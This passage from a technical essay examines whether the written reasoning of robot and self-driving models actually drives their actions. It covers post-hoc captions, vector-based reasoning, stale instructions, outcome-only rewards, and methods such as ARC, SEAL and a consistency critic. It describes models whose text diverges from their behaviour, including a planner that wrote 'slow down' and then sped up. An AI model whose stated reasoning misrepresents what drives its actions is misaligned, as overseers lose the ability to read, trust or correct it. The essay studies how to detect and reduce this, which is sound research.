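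Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewarded results such as a small trajectory error. An annotator judged the reasoning of both versions on 200 samples. When the later version's reasoning was better, its sideways error was usually smaller too. But the error also shrank when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. Evidently, some of the improvement in the path did not depend on better text. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits reinforcement learning with gains in reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and alignment, all of which could be real even if the better reasoning did not cause the more accurate trajectories.

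NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a separate 2-billion-parameter network that produces the trajectory. Neither Song and colleagues nor Manalu and colleagues tested it. The large differences between AutoVLA, ORION and the two earlier Alpamayo models give little basis for predicting how the new model would respond to an edited decision.

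## How designs move between directing text and describing text

An update can change whether a system's text directs its actions, even if the on-screen caption looks the same. The newer of the two Alpamayo driving models responded more to the meaning of its text than the older one did. Engineers can easily cause the opposite change by accident, because they usually redesign a robot to make it faster or more successful, and it can improve in both respects while its text loses influence over its actions.

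### Leaving the text out to save time

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced a vision-language-action model that writes text before it acts. The text covers the plan, the current subtask, the next movement (such as "move left"), and the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image. It takes about 350 tokens, the word pieces that a language model generates one at a time, while the action takes seven. Writing the text delays the action, but it seemed to improve performance. From the usual camera angle, the robot arm succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a model that learned from the same robot recordings but wrote nothing.

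The benefit could have come from using the text at run time or from having learned to write it. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. One method, called reasoning dropout, left the text out of some training examples, so the model learned to act with or without it. Another trained the model first only to write the text and then only to act. Both kinds of model can skip the text at run time. The team tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on a real arm with tasks from Bridge, a more varied collection of recordings.

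| Training and use | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Text in training and at run time | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout, no text at run time | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| Text first, then actions, no text at run time | 87.1% | 69.4% |
| No text in training or at run time | 82.0% | 50.5% |

On LIBERO-90, most of the benefit came from training with the text. The table compares separately trained models, but Chen and colleagues also tested the dropout model with and without the text, and it did well on these tasks either way. Their explanation is that the plans and object labels for a given LIBERO-90 task hardly vary, so the network can learn the information the text would provide. This fits the earlier argument that a controller loses little by ignoring text that the scene makes redundant.

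On Bridge, the model that wrote text at run time did 17 points better than the dropout model did without text. Without text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Task variety may not be the whole reason, because the Bridge experiments also used a larger network and a physical robot. Extra computing time probably doesn't explain the benefit, at least in simulation, because a model given meaningless filler tokens instead of reasoning did slightly worse than the model with no text.

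Skipping the text raised the speed from about 1 action a second to about 3.5. This comparison understates how much writing the text slows the model, because the slower speed was measured on a faster graphics processor running optimized software. On the same ordinary processor, without that optimization, the model with text ran at 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second and models without it ran at 3 to 4. A team that only needs its robot to do LIBERO-90 tasks would have little reason to accept this delay for a gain of 1.4 percentage points.

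If the team still wants a caption for the user, it can generate one in the background while the controller acts without it. The sentences could be identical to the old ones, but they would now be post-hoc narration. Chen and colleagues did not build such a display, so this is an inference from their design.

### Vectors in place of sentences

Engineers can also keep the reasoning step but remove the words. A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. When a language model sends a sentence to a controller, it converts vectors into words, and the controller converts the words back into vectors. Passing the vectors directly avoids both conversions.

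In Figure's *Helix*, an earlier version of the company's humanoid system, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters updates a single vector seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network combines the latest vector with fresh camera images and sets movement targets 200 times a second. The two networks train together on recorded movements, so the vector comes to contain whatever helps reproduce those movements. The user's command is still upstream text. When someone asked for "the desert item", the robot picked up a toy cactus. But the system produces no sentence between the command and the movement that a person could read or edit.

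Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, added a way to turn the vectors back into text. Their system replaces about 250 tokens of written reasoning with six vectors, in four steps:

1. A teacher model writes several passages of reasoning for each example, and the training software scores them by their results.
2. A student model produces six vectors instead of a passage. A small language model, the verbalizer, learns to turn vectors into text, and the student learns to produce vectors from which the verbalizer would sooner write the teacher's best passage than its worst.
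3. The student also predicts five points along the path that the gripper should follow.
4. The controller receives the internal states behind those five points, together with the scene and the instruction, and outputs the movement.

The robot doesn't need the verbalizer at run time, but developers can turn it on when they want an explanation. The same six vectors produce both the text and the movement, so editing the text doesn't change the movement. *Fast-ThinkAct* acknowledges that the verbalizer occasionally writes plausible but inaccurate descriptions, but says that these don't affect the robot's actions. This protects the quality of the movement, but it also makes mistakes in the text as easy to miss as those in the narrated robot's captions.

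Text did influence this system during training. When the team trained a student without using the verbalizer to favor good reasoning, its average score on three tests of planning and scene understanding fell from 52.8 to 48.5. The system is also much faster than its predecessor, ThinkAct, which writes out its reasoning. The advertised 89.3% reduction in delay compares a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, but the new system is still seven times as fast as a ThinkAct model of its own size.

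Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are the wrong medium for controlling movement. An instruction for a subtask stays the same through many short stretches of movement, so it contributes little to the next stretch. Their model instead uses up to two vectors, called thoughts, and never decodes them into text.

| | Helix | Fast-ThinkAct | Continuous Reasoning |
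|---|---|---|---|
| What the language side passes on | One vector | Internal states behind five path points | Up to two thought vectors |
| What else the controller uses | Camera images and the robot's posture | The scene and the instruction | The scene and the instruction |
| Text for people | None in Figure's description | Optional, decoded from the reasoning vectors | None |

Wu and colleagues are right that a sentence cannot specify every movement of the wrist, but users mostly want to intervene in choices that sentences describe well, such as whether the robot should use the sponge or the towel. A design could keep those choices in words and leave the details of the movement to vectors.

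To make sure the thoughts contain usable information, Wu and colleagues require a second copy of the model to predict the right movement from them. This is a weak test of whether anyone else could interpret the thoughts, because the copy's weights are a running average of the original's. The team also removed one shortcut by which each stretch of movement could bypass the thoughts. But the controller still receives the scene and the instruction, so movement can still bypass the thoughts that way.

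A robot can lose the intermediate text without getting worse at following its user. Wu and colleagues' model, whose reasoning is unreadable, succeeded in 37.1% of LIBERO-PRO trials that changed the goal of the task, compared with 24.8% for π0.5. The user's command had more influence on its results than on π0.5's.

There is also direct evidence that a readable interface can reduce performance. In *TIC-VLA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast controller through places with moving people. One version sent the controller target positions, which a person can plot on a map, and another sent it the language model's internal states. With the same training for delays, the first completed 19 of 85 simulated routes and the second completed 40. Target positions are not sentences, and a richer readable message might have done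 better, but results like this encourage engineers to choose the unreadable option.

### Text that arrives late

A language model can also write sentences that the controller uses, but too late to describe the current scene. Suppose the kitchen robot's language model produces one instruction a second and its controller outputs 15 actions a second. The previous instruction named the sponge, and then:

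- At 0.0 seconds, the language model receives an image with the sponge on the counter and starts to write.
- At 0.1 seconds, somebody takes the sponge away.
- At 1.0 seconds, the instruction "fetch the sponge" reaches the controller. The language model receives a new image.
- At 2.0 seconds, an instruction based on that new image replaces the old one.

After the sponge is removed and before the new instruction arrives, the controller outputs 28 actions using outdated text. *TIC-VLA* defines the delay as the time the language model took to finish plus the time since it finished. In this example, the delay is 1 second when the instruction arrives and 1.93 seconds when the controller last uses it.

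If the sponge disappears while the arm is reaching for it, a controller that follows the text keeps reaching for the empty spot. Adjusting for the missing sponge is more sensible, but then the text no longer describes what the controller is doing. Someone comparing the log with the video would count this as a failure to follow the text, even though the text may have directed the arm well until the sponge disappeared.

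The delay also limits editing. If the user changes "sponge" to "towel" at 1.5 seconds, the edit lasts for seven actions before the next instruction overwrites it. To have a lasting effect, the correction must also go to the language model.

Reusing old text often does little harm, because plans change more slowly than movements. *Fast ECoT* (2025) reuses reasoning while updating it in the background, because much of it stays the same from one camera image to the next. In the original embodied chain-of-thought study, the model succeeded in 63% of trials when it rewrote all its text before each action, 72% when it kept the high-level text for five steps, and 65% when one copy of the model wrote the text while another read it and acted. With 25 trials per method, these differences could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with the text staying correct for several steps, but also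 with the controller hardly needing it.

*Acting While Understanding* (2026) points out that a controller reusing guidance can still lack the information to determine how much of the task is complete. If the instruction is to wipe the counter twice, the arm may be in the same position after the first wipe as after the second, so the instruction and the current image are not enough to determine whether to continue.

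Many recent systems combine late guidance with vectors. In *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), the controller uses the most recent internal states from the language model's reasoning, along with a current observation. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) refreshes the guidance after each token, so the controller does not have to wait for the reasoning to finish. This complicates any log of the reasoning. The robot may act on the first half of a passage before the model has generated the second half, so the second half cannot have influenced those actions.

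Engineers can also train the controller to expect delays. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "context staleness" to mean how much older the language model's output is than the controller's camera image. During training, they pair the current image with language-model states from a randomly chosen earlier moment. Their controller runs 20 times a second regardless of the language model's size. On a real humanoid, it succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, while a version that waited for the language model succeeded in 16.

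TIC-VLA's controller also learns from delayed guidance, and its inputs include the length of the delay and how far the robot has moved in the meantime. In simulation, the controller acts ten times a second, while the language model finishes a passage every two seconds. Training for delays and adding these two inputs raised the number of completed routes from 26 to 40 out of 85. Without the robot's movement as an input, the number was 35.

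A controller can cope with old guidance by reinterpreting it, for example by working out that a turn described as three meters ahead is now one meter ahead. It can also rely less on the guidance and more on the camera, which strengthens the bypass path. A controller that has learned to do this might ignore a fresh correction too. A higher success rate does not show which method a controller has learned.

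TIC-VLA's results suggest that its controller did not learn to ignore the reasoning. After further training, the system completed 47 routes when the language model wrote out its reasoning and 34 when it did not, even though updates were eight times as frequent without the text. Generating the text evidently helped more than the more frequent updates did. But the controller receives the language model's internal states rather than the words, and the comparison doesn't show how the system would behave if the text meant something different.

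### Rewards that count only the outcome

TIC-VLA's further training used reinforcement learning. The reward depended on reaching the goal, making progress, avoiding collisions and keeping a suitable speed. It did not depend on whether the action matched the reasoning.

The reason such a reward does not protect the text is visible in the formula for what it measures. If the reward *r* depends only on the observation *o* and the action *a*, the expected reward in a given situation is

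Σ_a *r*(*o*, *a*) · p(*a* | *o*), where p(*a* | *o*) = Σ_z π(*z* | *o*) · π(*a* | *o*, *z*).

The second sum adds up the probability of the action over every text *z* the model might have written. Two systems with the same action probabilities in each situation therefore earn the same reward, however they use their text. Suppose a sponge and a towel are equally good for a spill, and two robots each name one at random in their text. The first robot fetches the object it named, while the second makes a separate random choice. Both fetch each object half the time and earn the same reward, but the first has a follow-through rate of 100% and the second has a rate of 50%.

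Outcome rewards can favor using the text when writing it helps the system find a better action, but only while the network has no equally good way to choose the action without it. The evidence is accordingly mixed. Wu and colleagues cite *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) as evidence that language models' answers can improve without their reasoning reliably becoming a cause of those answers. Alpamayo-1.5, however, responded more to the meaning of its text than its predecessor did, after additional reinforcement learning.

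### How a description becomes an instruction

A description of a finished action can also change a later action if the software saves it and a language model reads it again. In Voyager, for example, skill descriptions determined which programs the agent retrieved for its next task.

The narrated kitchen robot now has a memory that stores its captions. In the morning, a planner chooses the sponge because getting the towel would require opening a drawer. In the afternoon, the engineers let a language model choose the objects, using the user's request and the stored captions, and the controller carries out the model's instructions. The right-hand column shows what would happen if somebody corrected one word of the caption at 10:02.

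| Time | What happens | With "jammed" changed to "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The planner chooses the sponge, and the arm fetches it | The same |
| 10:01 | The narrator writes "I used the sponge because the towel drawer is jammed", and the software saves the sentence | The memory contains the correct reason from 10:02 |
| 14:00 | The user asks the robot to dry some glasses, and the language model reads the request and the memory | The same request, with a correct memory |
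| 14:01 | The model outputs "fetch the paper napkins", and the arm fetches them | The model outputs "open the drawer and fetch the towel", and the arm does so |

Replacing the caption with a different sentence leaves the probability of the morning's action unchanged but changes the probability of the afternoon's. The caption therefore describes the morning's action after the fact but influences the afternoon's. An engineer who tested only the morning's action would conclude that the caption was harmless.

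The mistake can also sustain itself. Because the robot avoids the drawer, it never gets evidence that the drawer opens. If the next caption reads "I used napkins because the towel drawer is jammed", the memory contains two entries that seem to confirm each other. The error enters through the memory, so a filter on the tablet would not help. The engineers would have to check the caption before saving it, or save the planner's record instead.

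The same thing happens without a database if the software includes earlier captions in the next prompt, or if a second robot reads the first robot's log. The second robot has no access to the planner's costs, so it is even less likely to detect that the reason is wrong.

An experiment with the original embodied chain-of-thought model shows that text can have a large influence on a robot's actions when it is fed back into the system. The researchers chose difficult tasks on which the robot succeeded only 32% of the time. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot then used the corrected text for five steps. The success rate rose by 48%, apparently in percentage points. Two models that did not write reasoning received the same kind of help through their instructions but benefited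 less.

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides evidence that this model could act on reasoning that someone else had corrected. The correction also interrupted the robot, so the result does not fully separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of the interruption. An irrelevant remark at the same moment would have been a useful control. According to the study, the model could also write one plan and carry out another, although in practice the text and the actions often matched.

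Descriptions can also influence a robot through its training data. To create training instructions for Helix, Figure gave a vision-language model video clips of robots that people were steering by remote control and asked what instruction would have produced the action in each clip. The model's answers describe movements that had already happened, but training on them helps determine how the robot responds to future commands. If the model consistently described sponges as towels, a user who asked for a towel might get a sponge.

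### From commentary to commands at Wayve

The British self-driving company Wayve moved from using language to describe driving to using it as part of driving. In 2023 it presented LINGO-1, an open-loop commentator, meaning that its output did not control the car. Wayve's press release, *Robot car talk*, promised that LINGO-1 could explain which factors affected "its driving decisions", but LINGO-1 made no driving decisions and could at best describe those of the system that drove the car.

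LINGO-2, from 2024, outputs both a path for the car and commentary, and it accepts instructions such as to turn or pull over. These instructions give language a way to direct the car that LINGO-1 lacked. The commentary could still only describe the driving, because it and the path may have a common cause.

Renz, Chen and colleagues at Wayve and the University of Tübingen later took up this gap in *SimLingo* (2025). They argue that a driving model's ability to answer questions about a scene is useful only if its answers agree with its actions. Agreement would make the answers more informative to a passenger, whether or not they influenced the driving.

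### When to repeat the tests

Few of these changes have been measured cleanly. The strongest evidence comes from changing one thing in a single trained system, as Chen and colleagues did with the text on LIBERO-90 and the TIC-VLA team did with written reasoning. The Bridge results and the comparison between target positions and internal states come from separately trained versions, so they show what a design can achieve rather than how a change affects one trained network. The moves from ThinkAct to Fast-ThinkAct and from LINGO-1 to LINGO-2 each changed several things at once. The Alpamayo models also differ in several ways, even though both received the same edits.

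The missing experiment would apply the same edits in the same scenes before and after a single design change. Developers are in a good position to run it, since they have both versions. These changes in particular could alter the result:

| Design change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| The robot skips its text, shortens it or writes it in the background | Edit the text at the point where the controller would use it, and see whether the action changes |
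| Vectors replace sentences | Insert the vectors from a towel run into a sponge run, then check both the action and the decoded text |
| Either component becomes faster or slower | Make the same edit early and late in an instruction's life, and match each action to the text that the controller had at that moment |
| The controller gets another camera or sensor | Change the instruction in scenes where both objects are visible and reachable |
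| Engineers retrain the controller on a narrower set of tasks, or with rewards for success alone | Compare contrary edits with paraphrases in the old and new versions |
| A new language model writes the instructions | Check whether the controller responds to paraphrases in the new model's style as it did to the old wording |
| Software saves the text, adds it to a prompt or sends it to another agent | Change a stored sentence and follow the next several actions, including those of other robots |

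## Training and run-time methods that tie actions to text

An edit test can show that a robot has stopped using its text, but it does not fix the problem. Engineers have tried to fix it by changing how the controller learns, rejecting unsuitable movements before the robot makes them, and rewarding text and movement that agree.

### A penalty for ignoring contrary text

In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with π0.5, the controller that often kept reaching for its usual object when the instruction named another. They first trained it on two existing styles of text, subtask labels and longer plans with lists of objects. In both cases, the part of the network that computes movements gave the text little attention. They suggest that the text added little to the information already in the image and the user's request.

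Their method, ARC, uses traces with more detail about the next movement. Each trace covers the state of the scene, why it matters, the effect the robot should produce, the movement that would produce it, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. When the task is to put a marker in a pot, for example, a trace may state that the marker is still on the table and that the gripper should line up for a stable grasp without toppling it. Language models wrote 1.2 million of these traces for about 75,000 existing robot recordings.

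Better text was not enough. After training on correct traces alone, π0.5's predicted movements changed little when it received conflicting traces for the same observation. The team therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with contradictory ones and added a penalty. Let *a* be the recorded movement and *a*⁻ the movement that the controller computes under the contradictory trace. The training loss is

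L = L_pred + λ · E[max(0, *m* − *d*(*a*⁻, *a*))²].

L_pred is the usual imitation loss, computed only for correct traces. The distance *d* is the average absolute difference between the two movements across seven joints, the gripper and 15 time steps, on a normalized scale. The margin *m* is 0.3 and the weight λ is 1. If the contradictory trace shifts the movement by 0.1, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. The penalty falls to 0.0025 for a shift of 0.25 and is zero for shifts of 0.3 or more.

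This penalizes the controller for ignoring the text, which nothing did in the example of the two kitchens. But the penalty only teaches the controller what not to do, because the recordings contain no example of the right movement under the contradictory trace. A robot told not to grasp the sponge could avoid the penalty by reaching for the towel, stopping, or swinging its arm into the glasses.

The contradictory traces for π0.5 also all begin with "Do not grasp the", followed by the target's name. Ordinary traces describe the scene instead, so the controller could avoid the penalty by reacting to those opening words, without learning to tell "sponge" from "towel".

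A second model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already produced different movements under conflicting traces, and adding the penalty brought no measurable gain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues point to its larger language component, which has 8 billion parameters compared with π0.5's 2 billion, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### What ARC's success rates show

At run time, a separate vision-language model writes the traces. It receives the user's instruction and two current camera images, and returns a paragraph of at most 900 characters. The team used an external writer because the controllers' own language components were less reliable at writing traces than at using them. In one run on a real robot, a new paragraph arrived about once a second while the controller ran at 15 actions a second. The controller also receives the images and instruction directly, so they can affect its actions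 without passing through the text.

RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, comes with vague, default and specific versions of each instruction. The success rates were:

| Instruction | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.2% | 45.1% |
| Default | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| Specific | 28.1% | 45.0% |

These gains do not prove that the controller depends on its traces, because the two columns differ in training as well as in text. Chen and colleagues showed that training a robot on reasoning can help even when it uses no reasoning at run time.

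Puthumanaillam and colleagues also replaced the external writer while keeping the trained controller fixed, and performance stayed comparable. They conclude that ARC is not tied to one writer, but a controller that ignored the traces would have given the same result.

The first row of the table is better evidence. The original π0.5 did 13 points worse with vague instructions than with specific ones, while the ARC version did no worse with vague ones. If ARC had only improved the controller's motor skills, success rates would probably have risen in every row without closing this gap. A more likely explanation is that the external model works out what a vague request means in the current scene and passes this to the controller. An experimenter could check this by giving the finished controller blank, paraphrased and swapped traces in the same scenes. The published experiments do not include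 this test for π0.5.

### Selecting a movement that fits the text

Run-time methods leave the trained network unchanged. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) presents one that computes each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and amplifies the difference. If the word "towel" shifts the planned movement two centimeters toward the towel, doubling the difference shifts it four. This can strengthen a weak response to text, but it has no effect if the controller ignores the instruction completely, because the two movements are then the same.

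A different method works even then. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of the controller π0 to alternate between writing a plan and moving. Its plans were usually right, but the movements did not always match them. In one example, the text called for picking up the soup and the arm grasped the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, adds a selection process:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
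2. It generates ten candidate movement sequences. Each runs in its own copy of a simulator, which supplies the images that the model needs to continue the sequence.
3. When a sequence ends, GPT-4o receives an image of the starting scene, images of the simulated result and the written step. It judges whether the result fulfills the step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Selection makes the text upstream even if the controller neglects it. Suppose a controller ignores its text and reaches for the sponge in 70% of attempts and the towel in 30%. If the text names the towel, and the simulator and the judge make no mistakes, the robot fetches the towel whenever at least one of the ten candidates does so. For *K* independent candidates that each have a probability *p* of fitting the text, the chance is

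1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *K* = 10, this is about 97%. If the text names the sponge instead, the robot almost always fetches the sponge. Editing the text therefore changes the action but not the candidates. The edit has to reach the judge, though, so changing only the controller's copy of the text would have no effect here.

If the controller reaches for the towel in only 1% of attempts, sampling ten candidates gives about a 10% chance of success. If it never reaches for the towel, selection cannot help.

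Wu and colleagues compared the same trained model with and without selection:

| Simulated test | Without selection | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training set | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |

The network is the same in both columns, so the gains come from selection. The judge rejects attempts at the wrong object, which makes actions follow the text more closely, but it also rejects clumsy attempts at the right object. Success rates do not separate the two effects. The gains also depended on the quality of the candidates. With the smallest training set, SEAL succeeded in 16% of trials on new combinations, compared with 18% for the model without selection.

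### What selection costs and what it relies on

Going from one candidate to ten raised the average computing time from 147 to 347 milliseconds per step. Some steps take much longer than the average, because a single GPT-4o query takes seven to ten seconds. The software checks several candidates in parallel and stops at the first success, but a kitchen robot dealing with a spill would still have to wait while the spill spread.

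Wu and colleagues tested SEAL in simulation and predicted outcomes with copies of the same simulated environment, so a sequence that worked in a copy was sure to work in the test. After a success, the software set all the copies to the successful end state and continued from there. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica to predict outcomes. If the replica predicted a firm grip on a sponge that was actually slippery, the robot would carry out a sequence that had passed the check and drop the sponge.

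The judge, GPT-4o, sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and was less accurate when objects blocked the view. To save time, it receives images of only the start and end of a movement, so it could approve one that knocks a glass but leaves it standing.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

In their comparison of Alpamayo driving models, Foutter and colleagues also measured error along the direction of travel. When the annotator judged the two versions' reasoning to be similar in quality, reinforcement learning reduced this error by a similar amount whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. The evidence is weak because the 200 samples were split into several small groups, but it led the team to reward the reasoning directly.

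They start with a strict definition of faithful reasoning as a chain. From the observation *o*, the model writes a scene description *z*₁, then a justification *z*₂, then a decision *z*₃ such as "yield" or "turn right", and finally outputs a trajectory *a*. Each item depends only on the one before it:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z*₁ | *o*) · p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · p(*z*₃ | *z*₂) · p(*a* | *z*₃).

If somebody replaces the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image cannot restore the original path by another route. This requirement is too strict for driving if taken literally, because the last term contains no image. The model would have to draw a path from words like "yield" and "lane keeping" without knowing the shape of the road. Foutter and colleagues' planner does use the image at this stage, and they treat the chain as an ideal from which to derive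 something they can check.

What they check is *consistency*. Let *R*(*u*, *v*) be 1 if item *v* fits item *u*, and 0 otherwise. They apply this to five pairs: image and scene description, scene description and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. The output is consistent if

F = ∏ *R*(*u*, *v*) = 1,

which requires all five pairs to fit. The proof that consistency is necessary goes as follows. In a model that satisfies the chain, each item comes from the previous one and therefore fits it. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbors, but the justification can affect the trajectory only through the decision, so they must fit too. With a perfect judge, every *R* is 1, and so is the product.

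The first step of this proof relies on the unstated assumption that the model carries out each step of the chain correctly. The chain requires each item to depend on the one before it, but an item can depend on the previous one without matching it. For example, a car that turned left whenever its decision was "turn right" would satisfy the chain but fail the consistency check. Consistency is therefore necessary only under this assumption.

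Consistency is not sufficient either, because a model could compute its path from the image alone and write matching text.

### The Pinocchio critic

Foutter and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, called Pinocchio, to judge whether each pair was consistent, so that consistency could be used as a reward. They trained it on 40,000 driving examples labeled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent examples equal weight, ranged from 78% for scene description and justification to 94% for justification and decision.

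The planner then learned from the reward

*r* = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + *r*_format,

where ADE is measured against the human driver's path, the sum runs over the five pairs, and the last term rewards correctly formatted output. The logarithm makes a clear contradiction expensive. If Pinocchio gives one pair a probability of 0.01, the reward falls by about 4.6, as much as if the average path error had grown by 4.6 meters.

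The team trained several planners from the same starting point with different rewards, using driving data from the United States. They tested them on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany:

| Reward | ADE | All five pairs consistent | Decision fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Path more likely under the model's own reasoning than under swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 73.4% |
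| Similarity to reference reasoning and path, graded by a general model | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Path error plus Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points and path error by about 4% compared with training on path error alone. Its advantage over the general model's grades was much smaller.

The reward in the second row comes closest to targeting dependence on the text. The planner gets a higher reward if its path becomes less likely when reasoning for a different maneuver replaces its own. Consistency hardly changed, but the planner may still have come to depend more on its text, since a consistency score does not measure dependence and the evaluation did not test the finished planners with edited text. For the same reason, the last row does not show that Pinocchio made the text a cause of the driving.

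Gemini also graded the final results. Because Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, the planner may have learned partly to produce reasoning that Gemini accepts. Human annotators had checked Gemini's labels beforehand, but training against a critic can reveal weaknesses that such a check would miss.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the planner handled rare dangers better. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 camera images, and then to compare each model's output with its output for the original scene. The Pinocchio planner's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% for the planner trained on path error alone and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. With only 66 scenes, that is a difference of five scenes to three, which could easily be chance.

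### Dependence, follow-through and consistency

| | ARC | SEAL | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it promotes | Dependence: contrary text changes the movement | Follow-through: the result fits the written step | Consistency: scene, reasons, decision and path fit together |
| When it acts | In training | Before each stretch of movement | In training |
| How it can fall short | The controller reacts to "Do not grasp the" but confuses "sponge" with "towel" | No candidate fits the text, or the simulator or judge is wrong | The planner ignores its text and writes text that matches its path |
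| Effect of typing "towel" over "sponge" | Uncertain until someone tests it | The robot fetches the towel if a candidate does so and passes the check | Uncertain, because the reward does not require any response to edits |

SEAL best supports someone who wants to edit or veto a robot's text, because the text determines which movements pass. It does not check the plan, so it will also carry out bad plans. Pinocchio checks more of the text, including whether the scene description matches the image and whether the justification follows from it. This helps a person who reads the text, but a justification can fit the scene and the decision without having produced the decision.

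The methods could support each other. A controller trained with ARC might generate more candidates that fit the text, which would give SEAL a better set to choose from. A critic like Pinocchio could check a trace against the camera image before any controller acts on it. Nobody has yet tested these combinations.

### The cost of obedience

A controller that follows its text more closely is also more likely to act on mistakes in that text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that ARC can carry the external model's errors into the robot's movements. If the gripper hides the marker from the camera, the model may wrongly write that the grasp has succeeded. A controller that follows this text then lifts the empty gripper and moves it to the pot.

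Correct text can also become wrong while the robot is using it. ARC's prompt for the external model warns that commanding a phase the robot has already finished "actively breaks the task". ARC's software checks the format and length of each paragraph but not whether it is true of the scene. It rejects paragraphs in the wrong format and keeps the last accepted one, so a formatting error leaves the controller with old text.

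Such errors may be common. In the German driving test, Gemini judged that even the Pinocchio planner's scene description did not match the camera image in 31% of cases. In those cases, a car that satisfied Foutter and colleagues' strict chain would have only that description as information about the road.

The hazard test gives a rough idea of what a bypass path can contribute. The Pinocchio planner's path was a proper response in 21 of the 66 scenes, but its text was in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path was right when the text was not. If the path had depended on the text alone, the car would probably have missed some of those hazards. The opposite also happened. In at least seven of the 12 scenes with a proper response in the text, the text and the path did not match well enough to pass the combined test. In one published example, where following the text would have helped, the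 planner trained on path error wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

### When a bypass path is a safeguard

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes how an instruction can influence a robot too strongly, triggering a familiar movement that overrides what the camera shows. The robot may then reach for where the sponge usually is. The paper proposes strengthening the route by which the controller locates the named object in the image, and weakening the direct route from the instruction to a familiar movement. The text would still determine the target, but the robot would use the image to decide where to reach.

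It is harder to decide whether the camera should ever overrule the text's choice of target. Suppose the text names the wrong object in 5% of scenes, and the controller can use the camera to override it. Assume that overriding a wrong text always leads to the right object, and overriding a correct text always leads to a wrong one. If the controller catches 80% of the wrong texts and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct ones, its error rate is

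0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95*f*.

An obedient controller has an error rate of 5%. Overriding reduces this to 2.9% when *f* = 2% but increases it to about 5.8% when *f* = 5%, and makes no difference when *f* is about 4.2%. With text this reliable, a bypass path reduces errors only if it rarely interferes with correct text. A learned controller that returns to its training habits whenever the text is unusual will not meet this condition.

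The calculation also leaves out the user, who may change "sponge" to "towel" because the sponge is dirty. If the camera doesn't show the dirt, a controller that treats the correction as an error will still fetch the sponge.

Limiting what the bypass path can do can keep most of the protection. The camera could guide the arm, slow it down or stop it, but only the text could set a new target. If the text named a sponge that was no longer there, the robot would stop and request a new instruction. If a filter deleted the word "knife", the robot would have no target and would stay still. The robot would therefore fail some runs that it could have completed by guessing correctly. In a car, stopping can itself be dangerous, so the bypass path would also need to be able to steer around an obstacle.

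An engineer who builds such a limit needs to test it with two kinds of edits. An edit that names a missing object should stop the robot, and an ordinary correction from "sponge" to "towel" should redirect it.
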